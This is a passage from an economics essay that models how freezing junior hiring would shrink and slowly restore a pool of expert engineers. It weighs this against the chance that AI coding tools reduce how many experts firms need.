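A shortage of experts would develop slowly and take a long time to correct. Suppose an industry has 100 experts, four of whom retire and are replaced each year, and a beginner takes eight years to become an expert. If firms cut their intake of beginners by a fifth, the number of experts stays at 100 for eight years. It then falls by 0.8 a year, so the industry still has 92 experts 18 years after the cut.

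Now suppose firms hire no beginners for five years and then return to their old rate.

| Year | What happens | Experts at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Firms hire no beginners | 100 |
| 6–8 | Firms hire at the old rate | 100 |
| 9–13 | The missing beginners would have become experts | 80 |
| 14–16 | New experts replace those who retire | 80 |
| 17–21 | Extra beginners become experts, if firms doubled their intake in years 9–13 | 100 |

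Firms would see no sign of a shortage until year 9. Even if they responded immediately by doubling their intake, the number of experts would stay below 100 for about twelve years. If they only went back to their usual intake, the number would stay at 80 until they hired more.

In the meantime, each remaining expert would have more work and could probably demand higher pay. But with 80 experts instead of 100, development would still be spread among far more than a handful of engineers. Those who remained would also owe their position partly to having started their careers before the freeze, rather than to being the best of their generation. Higher pay could reduce the shortage by attracting experts from other countries or persuading older ones to postpone retirement.

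The calculation assumes that the industry will keep needing 100 experts. In Garicano's model, tools that leave juniors with fewer questions reduce the number of experts a firm needs. If better AI reduced the need to 60, a fall to 80 experts would cause no shortage. Coding tools went from autocomplete to autonomous agents in about three years, less than half the time it takes to train an expert in this example. If progress continues at that pace, AI may take over much of the experts' work before the beginners who weren't hired would have been ready for it. But if AI stays good at writing code while people still have to judge designs and take responsibility for failures, a hiring freeze now could keep expert work concentrated among fewer people into the 2040s.
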